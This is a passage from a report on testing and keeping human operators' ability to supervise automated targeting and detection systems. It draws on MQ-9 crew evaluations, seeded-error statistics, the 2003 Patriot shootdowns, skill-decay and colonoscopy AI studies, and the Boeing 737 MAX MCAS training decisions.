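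Crew members take written tests, including one on emergency actions that they must recall in the right order. Anyone who fails that test may not fly in their crew position until they pass it. Crew members also work through simulated emergencies and fly a mission. The examiner grades most areas as qualified, qualified with minor errors, or unqualified. The table lists some failing standards from the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Aircrew Evaluation Criteria* (2023).

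| Area | Who is graded | What earns a failing grade |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Sensor operator | Finding fewer than 60% of the assigned targets |
| Tracking a moving target | Sensor operator | Losing it for good, or letting it leave the picture three or more times |
| Analysing the target | Sensor operator | Failing to identify its key features or determine its status |
| Attacking | Both | Fewer than 50% of attacks assessed as valid |
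| Coordination | Pilot | Releasing a weapon without strike clearance |
| Unplanned targets | Both | Attacking outside the rules of engagement |

The percentages are based on very few attempts. In the manual's sample record, three of five simulated attacks were valid. That score of 60% is above the 50% threshold, but it is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Grading therefore has to rely heavily on the examiner's judgement, and the manual allows an examiner to award a higher grade than the score warrants by recording a justification.

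### How a qualification lapses

After passing, crew members have to keep repeating the main tasks, and those with less experience have to repeat them more often. Most crew members count as experienced after 550 flight hours, up to half of which can be in a simulator.

| Task | Days allowed between repetitions, less experienced | Days allowed, experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Mission flight | 30 | 45 |
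| Missile or guided bomb delivery | 45 | 60 |
| Tracking a moving target | 45 | 60 |
| Attacking a moving target | 45 | 60 |
| Automatic landing, if certified for it | 45 | 60 |

A crew member who misses a limit is no longer current and must show an instructor that they can still do the task. If their currency in mission flights or weapons stays lapsed for 180 days, they lose the qualification. Crews review emergency procedures every month, and those who miss the deadline cannot fly until they complete the review.

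Commanders also count recent flights. In a U.S. Air Force example, a Captain Smith needs four training flights a month, or ten over three months, to stay combat mission ready. Smith flies once in February, then leaves for two months of staff work. The three-month total is seven, so the squadron commander puts Smith on probation. Smith doesn't fly in March, and the commander has to withdraw the status. Crew members also lose the status if they fail a periodic evaluation, and they then need to requalify and be certified by the commander again.

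These rules help keep operators in practice but do little to test their judgement, because a sensor operator stays current in tracking by performing the task every 45 or 60 days, whether or not the software made a mistake that the operator needed to catch.

### What these tests measure about supervising a model

None of the tactical grading criteria for the MQ-9 requires the examiner to include a wrong label or a missed detection in the test, though some cover steps that could help a crew catch one. An operator who has to identify a target's key features might notice that an object labelled "armoured vehicle" has a tow bar. The strike clearance rule involves a second person, who could also object.

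The U.S. Air Force applies the same tracking criteria whether operators follow a target by hand or with software, and those criteria do not grade how well operators supervise the software. If the software switches to the wrong truck, the picture still shows a truck in the centre, so an examiner counting how often the target leaves the picture might not notice. To grade supervision, the examiner would need to know which truck was which and record whether the operator spotted the switch.

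The rule for excusing missed targets has a similar problem. The examiner does not count a target as missed if bad weather or a verified sensor malfunction prevented the operator from finding it. This is fair when a camera breaks. But when a detector fails to mark a truck that is visible in the raw picture, the operator is supposed to catch the mistake. An examiner who treated it as an equipment fault would excuse the operator for missing the truck.

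Training on automatic take-off and landing comes closer to testing whether crews can supervise automation. Crews learn when to engage and disengage it, what the drone will do if it loses its link, and how to verify a runway that someone created from imagery. However, crews can usually tell when a landing has gone wrong, whereas a trailer that the software has mislabelled looks like an ordinary detection.

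When an examiner tests a required skill in a simulator, an existing rule requires the simulator to have the same software as the unit's operational system. This rule would suit learned models well because it would keep crews from passing on an old version of a detector. The rule allows an oral examination if no suitable simulator or aircraft is available, but a crew member who can describe a detector's weaknesses may still fail to recognize them on a screen.

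Patriot's gunnery tables test people who supervise conventional automation. They cannot show whether a crew understands a model whose mistakes depend on its training data.

### What a test of judgement has to contain

Hawley and Mares want operators to avoid both blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust of it. A test can detect both problems only if the software is right in some of its cases and wrong in others. The table gives invented examples for a vehicle detector.

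| Type of trial | What the crew sees | Good response | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | A box around a real armoured vehicle | Accept the label | Rejecting good labels |
| Seeded error, wrong label | A farm trailer marked "armoured vehicle" | Reject it | Accepting false labels |
| Seeded error, missed target | A truck under netting with no box | Find and report it | Searching only where there are boxes |
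| Ambiguous case | A vehicle half hidden by a barn | Get another view or ask the commander | Guessing under pressure |
| Abort | A real target, but a bus stops beside it after approval | Stop the attack | Carrying on because the decision has been made |

A crew could get full marks by rejecting every output if the test included no correct ones. If the test never required an abort, a crew could pass by judging the system's label correctly and then paying no more attention.

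Ambiguous cases are the hardest to mark, because the picture does not show clearly what the object is. Several experienced operators would have to agree beforehand which responses are acceptable. If they cannot agree, the case is better suited to discussion than to a scored test. Seeded errors and ambiguous cases should come from recordings of the real model where possible, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

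### How many seeded errors are enough

If a model is wrong in 2% of engagements, an examiner who runs 1,500 trials without seeding any errors would expect 1,500 × 0.02 = 30 model mistakes, though the actual number could easily be anywhere from 20 to 40. By seeding errors, the examiner can include exactly 30 in a much shorter test.

Now suppose a crew catches all 30. Its true miss rate, the share of model mistakes it would fail to catch in the long run, may still be well above zero. If the miss rate is p, the chance of catching one error is 1 − p, and the chance of catching 30 in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which such a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

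(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

For n errors instead of 30, p is approximately 3/n when p is small. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). Since ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n × p is about 3.

| Seeded errors, all caught | Upper limit from 3/n | Exact upper limit | Unseeded trials needed to expect as many errors |
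|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 500 |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 1,500 |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 15,000 |

If the crew misses one of the 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

The model errs in 2% of engagements, so a crew that misses 10% of those errors would let through mistakes in about 0.2% of engagements, or 3 in 1,500. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistakes are, since the three could be wasted missiles or attacks on buses.

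The calculation also assumes that every seeded error is equally hard to catch. If 15 of the 30 are false labels and 15 are missed targets, a perfect score only supports an upper limit of about 18% on the crew's failure rate for each kind. Catching 30 mislabelled trailers would be almost no evidence that a crew can find trucks under netting.

A pass mark of 30 out of 30 would also fail many good crews. A crew that misses only 2% of errors has a 55% chance of catching all 30. If the service allows one miss, 88% of such crews would pass, but so would 18% of crews that miss 10% of errors. A longer test would separate the two groups better, but it would take more time and require more recorded model mistakes.

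Services could also pool results across crews. Air Combat Command already requires units to look for trends across all their evaluations. If 20 crews each caught all 30 seeded errors, the 600 catches would put the upper limit for the average miss rate at about 0.5%. That would be good evidence about the course, but the limit for any single crew would still be about 10%.

### Why crews may do better in the test than in service

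The model is wrong 2% of the time in service. A test with 30 errors at that rate would need 1,500 trials and, at 30 seconds a trial, would take 12.5 hours. An examiner could put the same 30 errors into 150 trials and finish in 75 minutes, but the model would then appear to be wrong 20% of the time, ten times as often as in service.

A crew would soon notice if one label in five were wrong, and it would make sense to zoom in on each box because about one careful check in five would find a mistake. When only one label in fifty is wrong, a crew may check dozens without finding a mistake and start to skip the check. Hawley and Mares regard it as well established that people are very poor monitors of automated systems, and Lyell and Coiera's review found more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate.

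Suppose a crew catches 95% of errors in the short test but only 70% after weeks of seeing mostly correct labels. It would then miss nine of 30 real errors, rather than the one or two expected from the test. The 3/n rule cannot correct for this because it describes the crew's performance only under test conditions.

Spreading seeded errors over several weeks of ordinary exercises would give a more realistic result than concentrating them in a short test. Unannounced tests also help, and Air Combat Command requires its units to have a programme of no-notice evaluations that commanders can use when they choose. But a surprise test full of errors would still put the crew on alert within a few minutes. A service could test one group of crews with errors in 2% of trials and a similar group with errors in 20%, then use the difference in their scores to estimate how much the short test overstates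 performance.

### Career fields for robotics

Testing MQ-9 crews depends on squadrons whose members fly as their main job. The US military has been slower to decide who will specialise in smaller drones and other robots.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. He also said that the Pentagon was phasing in new frameworks for job specialties in each military department, to create career paths for "autonomous warfighters" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would set up its own component of the command.

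Two months after the announcement, the services were still waiting for direction on robotics career fields and ratings. The memo of 30 November set a target of 4 December for that direction. Vincent published the memo's contents on 2 December, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the target. The announcement and the memo show that new career paths are planned, but Vincent's accounts of them do not name any specialty, course or crew test that a service has issued.

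The Pentagon also plans to send the president its nominee for head of the command by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation the planners want, the defense secretary would delegate existing authorities instead under the memo's plan.

A career field would make regular testing easier because its members would stay in the work long enough to gain experience, and someone would have to track their qualifications. Creating the field would not settle the pass mark or whether the test includes any model mistakes. The field may also leave out marines in rifle squads who carry the Bolt-M, who probably have fewer chances than MQ-9 crews to practise with the software or see it fail.

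## Keeping manual and override skills

A test score measures what a crew could do on the day of the test. Skills fade without use, and automation removes much of the daily practice that maintains them. An analyst who used to search every treeline by eye may do so only a few times a year once a detector marks objects in the images.

To recover from a software mistake, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, decide to override the system, and then do the task by hand. These three abilities can fade at different rates, so a drill that preserves one may do little for the others.

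### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the problem for industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which often includes the rare and abnormal cases.
2. The operator now mostly watches, and physical skills get worse without use, especially timing. A former expert who takes over may overcorrect, and then cannot tell whether the plant is misbehaving or the correction was clumsy.
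3. Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens.
4. Someone who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.
5. An operator usually has to take over because something has already gone wrong. The job then demands more skill than usual from a person who has had less practice than usual.

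Even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour while watching a display where little happens. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person watching it cannot check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

The loss of manual skills may take years to appear. Bainbridge worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills they had learned through manual work, and that their successors would never acquire them. The first crews to use a vehicle detector will include people who learned to search without one. If they cope well when the detector fails, a service could wrongly assume that later crews will too.

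### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should reply automatically if an aircraft is friendly, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

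The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory causes. Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to reach their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

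The inquiry described the crew as fully trained but also counted the training as a cause. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had studied generic threats but had not focused on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The second shootdown happened after commanders had tried to prevent a repeat. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone could recheck a target before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.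 There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that an Army board wanted the tactical director reprimanded for not aborting the interceptor in flight, which Hawley considered unfair and a product of hindsight. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Practice at predicting what the system would do after each order might have helped with that, but practice at operating the launchers by hand would not have.

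The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success overall, but identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The main IFF system performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. Air defence units did not share information well, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, so a system that mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would produce about as many false alarms as correct detections.

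It is debatable how many of these failures better training could have prevented. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as one of four cases for a theory that military accidents come partly from flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software. The British findings support both this explanation and the one based on training. A more sceptical crew might have held fire for a few more seconds, but it would still have had no IFF response, missing codes and no view of the wider airspace.

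### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley traces the problem to Patriot's automatic mode, which was borrowed from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use that mode. Ballistic missiles made the mode necessary in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army became confident in it. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about this way of using automation.

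In Hawley's view, the Army trusted the system naively and failed to see that supervising automation is a different job from controlling a weapon. Training focused on certifying people so they could join the crew rotation. Crews needed hard cases that would teach them when to trust the system and when to look more closely, rather than the rote drills that the Army's board had criticised. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require of the operator.

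By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions, and put incidents like those of 2003 into its courses. Instructors taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track, which gave them direct practice in deciding whether to override it.

Hawley thought the changes fell well short. The Army had mostly added material to old courses without making the training substantially longer. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. During tests of new software, incidents like those of 2003 still happened, particularly when events did not follow the script. This is one insider's judgement, though an insider with more than 35 years' experience of such systems. Army training may have improved since.

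### How quickly skills fade

Researchers usually measure skill loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. A loss of one standard deviation would drop an average performer to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group.

The standard reference on skill decay is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023) summarises its findings in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. Performance fell by only 0.01 standard deviations within a day of training, but by 1.40 after more than a year without practice. The average loss was larger for cognitive tasks (1.15) than for physical ones (0.75).

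The figure for a year is less reliable than it seems, because about half the results covered a week or less and only 2%, about four results, covered more than a year. Many of the tasks were also laboratory exercises, such as mazes. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis limited to training relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

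*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis, is more useful for setting refresher dates. It combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without use, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about 6.5 months, but took about 13 months to lose half of the speed they had gained. An out-of-practice operator may therefore still work through a screen of detections quickly while getting more of them wrong, and an instructor who mainly timed the crew could miss the decline.

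These averages cover very different tasks, and none measures how long operators remember a detector's weaknesses. But if the difference between cognitive and physical tasks holds for weapon crews, they will need to refresh their judgement about when to override sooner than their hand movements.

### Airline pilots who noticed the fault and followed it anyway

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew with different amounts of automation, then had to navigate with older radio equipment that none of them still practised using.

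The 16 pilots' hand-eye skills had mostly survived. They made few serious errors on the approach to landing, even with both the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to steer switched off. Their navigation was much worse. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

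Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the automatic warnings.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
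| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many did not act on it in time. Three-quarters of the pilots followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off, although the cockpit had another that worked. All five who did not cross-check the altimeters ended up at the wrong height. If a service tested only whether operators notice faults, these pilots would have received nearly full marks.

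Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors and took longer to sort out the airspeed fault. Casner and colleagues suggest that people keep their cognitive skills by actively following what the automation does. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation among 16 pilots. The experiment also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so some of them may never have been good at these tasks.

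Weapon operators would probably do worse at noticing, because a wrong label looks just like a correct one.

### Endoscopists after working with a detector

Doctors who inspect the bowel for growths during a colonoscopy do work closer to a detector operator's. AI software can mark possible polyps on the video, and the doctor decides what each one is. One quality measure is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous.

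A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

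Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, so the decline may have other explanations. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating.

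Newer evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
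| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reaches a similarly reassuring conclusion from a study by Okumura and colleagues. But the Norwegian result does not rule out a real loss. The confidence interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few procedures in the last phase.

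If doctors do lose skill after using AI, a change in how they look at the screen could explain it. In a letter printed alongside that of van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far when they had AI assistance. They infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. A weapon operator who did the same would miss a truck under netting if the software had not marked it.

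Taken together, these studies justify testing crews for deskilling, but they are too weak to predict how much a crew would lose.

### Drills, periods without automation, and refreshers

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. A drone crew could do this by turning the detector off and searching one area by eye at the start of each training flight. Such drills take little extra effort when the equipment is already running, but they mainly preserve the ability to do the task by hand. They don't train operators to decide when to override the detector, because the operators already know it is off.

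Longer periods with the automation off show how well people work without it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule these periods and to measure performance with and without AI separately. During these periods, people lose whatever help the software would have given. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about eight fewer procedures per hundred when they worked without AI before the trial's second phase. A military unit would do better to switch the detector off in training, or to have a second crew watch the same area with the detector on.

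To practise overrides, trainees need cases where the software is wrong, including some they have not seen before. In Casner's experiment, pilots whose airlines at least sometimes gave them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because the practice covered only a few familiar faults. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Instructors can reduce that risk by planting errors only in exercises and telling crews afterwards how often the real system fails.

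A service can set refresher dates by measuring decay, instead of applying the same currency rule to every task. In an invented example, crews catch 50% of seeded errors before a course and 90% after it. If they lose half of that 40-point gain in 6.5 months, at a steady rate, they lose about 3 points a month:

- average score after three months: 90 − (3 × 3.1) = about 81%
- average score after six months: 90 − (6 × 3.1) = about 71%.

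The service would need a refresher about every three months to keep the average above 80%. Roughly half the crews would be below 80% by then, so a standard that applies to every crew would need more frequent refreshers. For 80 people and a two-hour session, moving from two refreshers a year to four would raise crew time from 320 to 640 hours a year, and would also require instructors and new recordings.

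The measurement also takes effort because the service has to retest separate groups after different gaps. Each test gives operators practice, so retesting the same group would inflate its later scores. The effort would be worthwhile for override decisions, where the published averages are least informative.

### When attacks come too fast for people

A common objection is that manual drills are a waste of time for a weapon that has to react in seconds, since nobody can steer an interceptor into a ballistic missile by hand.

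Hawley rightly accepts that defending against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation, and that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed. Bainbridge similarly argued that if a failure in a plant develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Too much human control can also make a defense too slow. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required its own specific approval for every Patriot shot, and getting that approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. Hawley thinks this requirement effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it did no harm only because no more missiles came.

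Neither crew in 2003 needed to guide an interceptor by hand. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters needed to remember what "ready" would do in automatic mode. Commanders also choose the mode before an attack starts, when they have time to consider how many friendly aircraft are nearby.

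For the fastest weapons, a service could drop drills in tasks that no person can perform and spend the time on choosing the mode, querying doubtful tracks, holding fire and aborting an interceptor in flight. Crews should practise these against both false tracks and real salvos, so that they also learn when to let the system fire. With slower weapons, a crew whose vehicle detector fails can still search the picture by eye if its members have kept in practice.

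## How aviation trains pilots for a changed aircraft, and the 737 MAX

Airline pilots also have to adapt when engineers change an aircraft they already know how to fly. Civil aviation has a formal method for deciding how much retraining each change requires. The method failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. A software function that most of its pilots had never heard of contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

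### Type ratings and levels of difference

A type rating is a permanent endorsement on a pilot's certificate for one type of aircraft. In the United States, a captain needs one to fly any large or jet-powered aeroplane. Variants of a type often share a rating, so a pilot qualified on an older 737 can move to a newer one after differences training, which covers only what has changed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, decides how much differences training pilots need. It does this through a Flight Standardization Board, a group of FAA staff who evaluate a new or modified aircraft. The current guidance, FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), has five levels of difference.

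| Level | Minimum training | Check afterwards | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or revised manual pages | None | An updated version of a familiar engine |
| B | A lecture, video or computer-based lesson | Oral, written or computer test | A new audio system |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces one system | Test on a similar device | A different flight management computer |
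| D | Flying manoeuvres in a device that responds in real time | Test of the affected manoeuvres and systems | A speed brake with variable positions |
| E | A high-fidelity full flight simulator or the aircraft itself | Full proficiency check | Major differences in handling |

The board sets training and checking levels separately, so a change could require Level C training but only a Level B check. Level A is suitable only if a pilot could skip or forget the information without reducing safety. Level E usually means that pilots need a new type rating. A change can reach a high level without affecting how the aircraft flies. The Federal Register (2007) gives the example of the Boeing 767-400, whose displays and switch positions put it at Level D compared with the 767-200.

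A manufacturer's changes go through several steps before they receive a level:

1. The manufacturer chooses an existing aircraft for comparison, lists the differences, and proposes training levels and tests.
2. The board agrees the plan and selects test pilots who are current on the old aircraft but have had no training on the new one.
3. If the manufacturer expects Level A or B, the pilots take a flight check in the old aircraft and then in the new one. A pass confirms the low level. The board can also approve minor changes by analysis, without a flight.
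4. For larger changes, the pilots first fly both aircraft so that the board can compare their handling. Failure at this stage leads to Level E.
5. Otherwise, the pilots take the proposed training and a check, then fly under realistic conditions, with ordinary weather and air traffic control.
6. The board publishes its findings, and airlines use them to write courses for FAA approval.

These tests measure what pilots can do, which is better evidence than a manufacturer's assurance that two aircraft are alike. But the manufacturer writes the list of differences, and the board is unlikely to test pilots on a change it does not know about.

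### What MCAS did and how it grew

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and decided to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and it is highly critical of both Boeing and the FAA.

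The new engines were too large for the old position under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft behaved when its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. Engine thrust could push the nose up further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also became easier to pull, although FAA rules required a smooth response.

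Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose indicated a high angle of attack, this software moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down unnecessarily.

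Boeing had already put a more cautious version of MCAS on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors supplying MCAS | At least two | One at a time |
| Stabilizer movements per activation | One | Repeated |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Carry out the procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

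At first, MCAS on the MAX could act only at high speed and move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly countered a test pilot's adjustments, another engineer noted that a pilot working against it could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, but did not regard this as a safety problem. Participants in a review meeting decided that a redesign was unnecessary.

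### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

In June 2013 a Boeing employee summarised a meeting about how to describe MCAS. The employee wrote that there might be "greater certification and training impact" if the company emphasised that MCAS was new. The team planned to keep the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that also moves the stabilizer.

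The description was technically correct but misleading for training. Indonesian accident investigators later pointed out that MCAS moves the stabilizer faster than speed trim does, and that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake one for the other.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign that made MCAS more powerful. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA asking to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. The email described MCAS as "completely transparent to the flight crew" and active only far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did. In January 2017 Boeing also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables of differences between the old and new aircraft.

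The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been revised, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training levels said they did not, Courthouse News reported. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the changes. Boeing says it told the FAA about MCAS many times and that FAA staff saw the expanded version in test flights. Both accounts can be true, because a regulator's training specialists may not hear about a change even when its test pilots have been told.

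Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, without unnecessary system details. This is reasonable, since a long manual can bury important warnings, but a description of MCAS could have been short. In 2014 Boeing explained the original version to Southwest Airlines in two slides.

The omission also led to criminal cases. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

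### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

Boeing aimed to keep differences training at Level B and no longer than 16 hours. Pilots of the previous 737 could then learn about the MAX from a computer lesson, and airlines would not have to pay for simulator sessions or take pilots off flights to attend them. In May 2013 the chief project engineer listed adding MCAS as one of the risks to this goal.

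Simulators were also scarce. In February 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot warned colleagues that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers. Boeing had another reason to avoid the requirement, because Southwest's order included a $1 million rebate clause tied to simulator training.

Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training affected the aircraft's design as well as the pilots' course. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing left out a backup airspeed indicator partly because it might have triggered a requirement for simulator training. After the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing's chief technical pilot persuaded one airline to drop its own plan for simulator sessions.

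Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that Level B was a design objective and that the decision belonged to the FAA, which was formally true. The rules then in force, in the FAA's *AC 120-53B* (2013), provided for a board to evaluate modified aircraft. In 2015 FAA staff expected several systems other than MCAS to require simulator training, but in August 2016 the agency provisionally chose Level B. The board set the training level without knowing the full extent of MCAS.

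### The assumption that pilots would react in four seconds

Boeing expected pilots to treat a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, a known fault in which an electric motor keeps moving the stabilizer. They would recognise it, switch the motor off and adjust the stabilizer by hand. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would do this within four seconds.

Boeing tested the scenario in a simulator in 2012. One test pilot reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", because the aircraft had gained too much speed to recover. One failure in such a small trial was a strong reason to test more pilots, especially ordinary airline pilots. Instead, Boeing described four seconds as typical and repeated both results in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign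 that anyone gave the ten-second result to the FAA.

The assumption also affected the hardware. Under FAA guidance, the failure of one component should not cause a catastrophe, which in practice means having backups. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, so it did not require the system to use a second sensor. In internal documents, it justified the lower rating by assuming "pilot training to recognize the runaway" and good teamwork. Boeing was therefore relying on trained pilots to make the design safe while it worked to keep MCAS out of their training.

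The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilot reaction times. It also noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to react than test-flight guidance suggests.

### What the two crews faced

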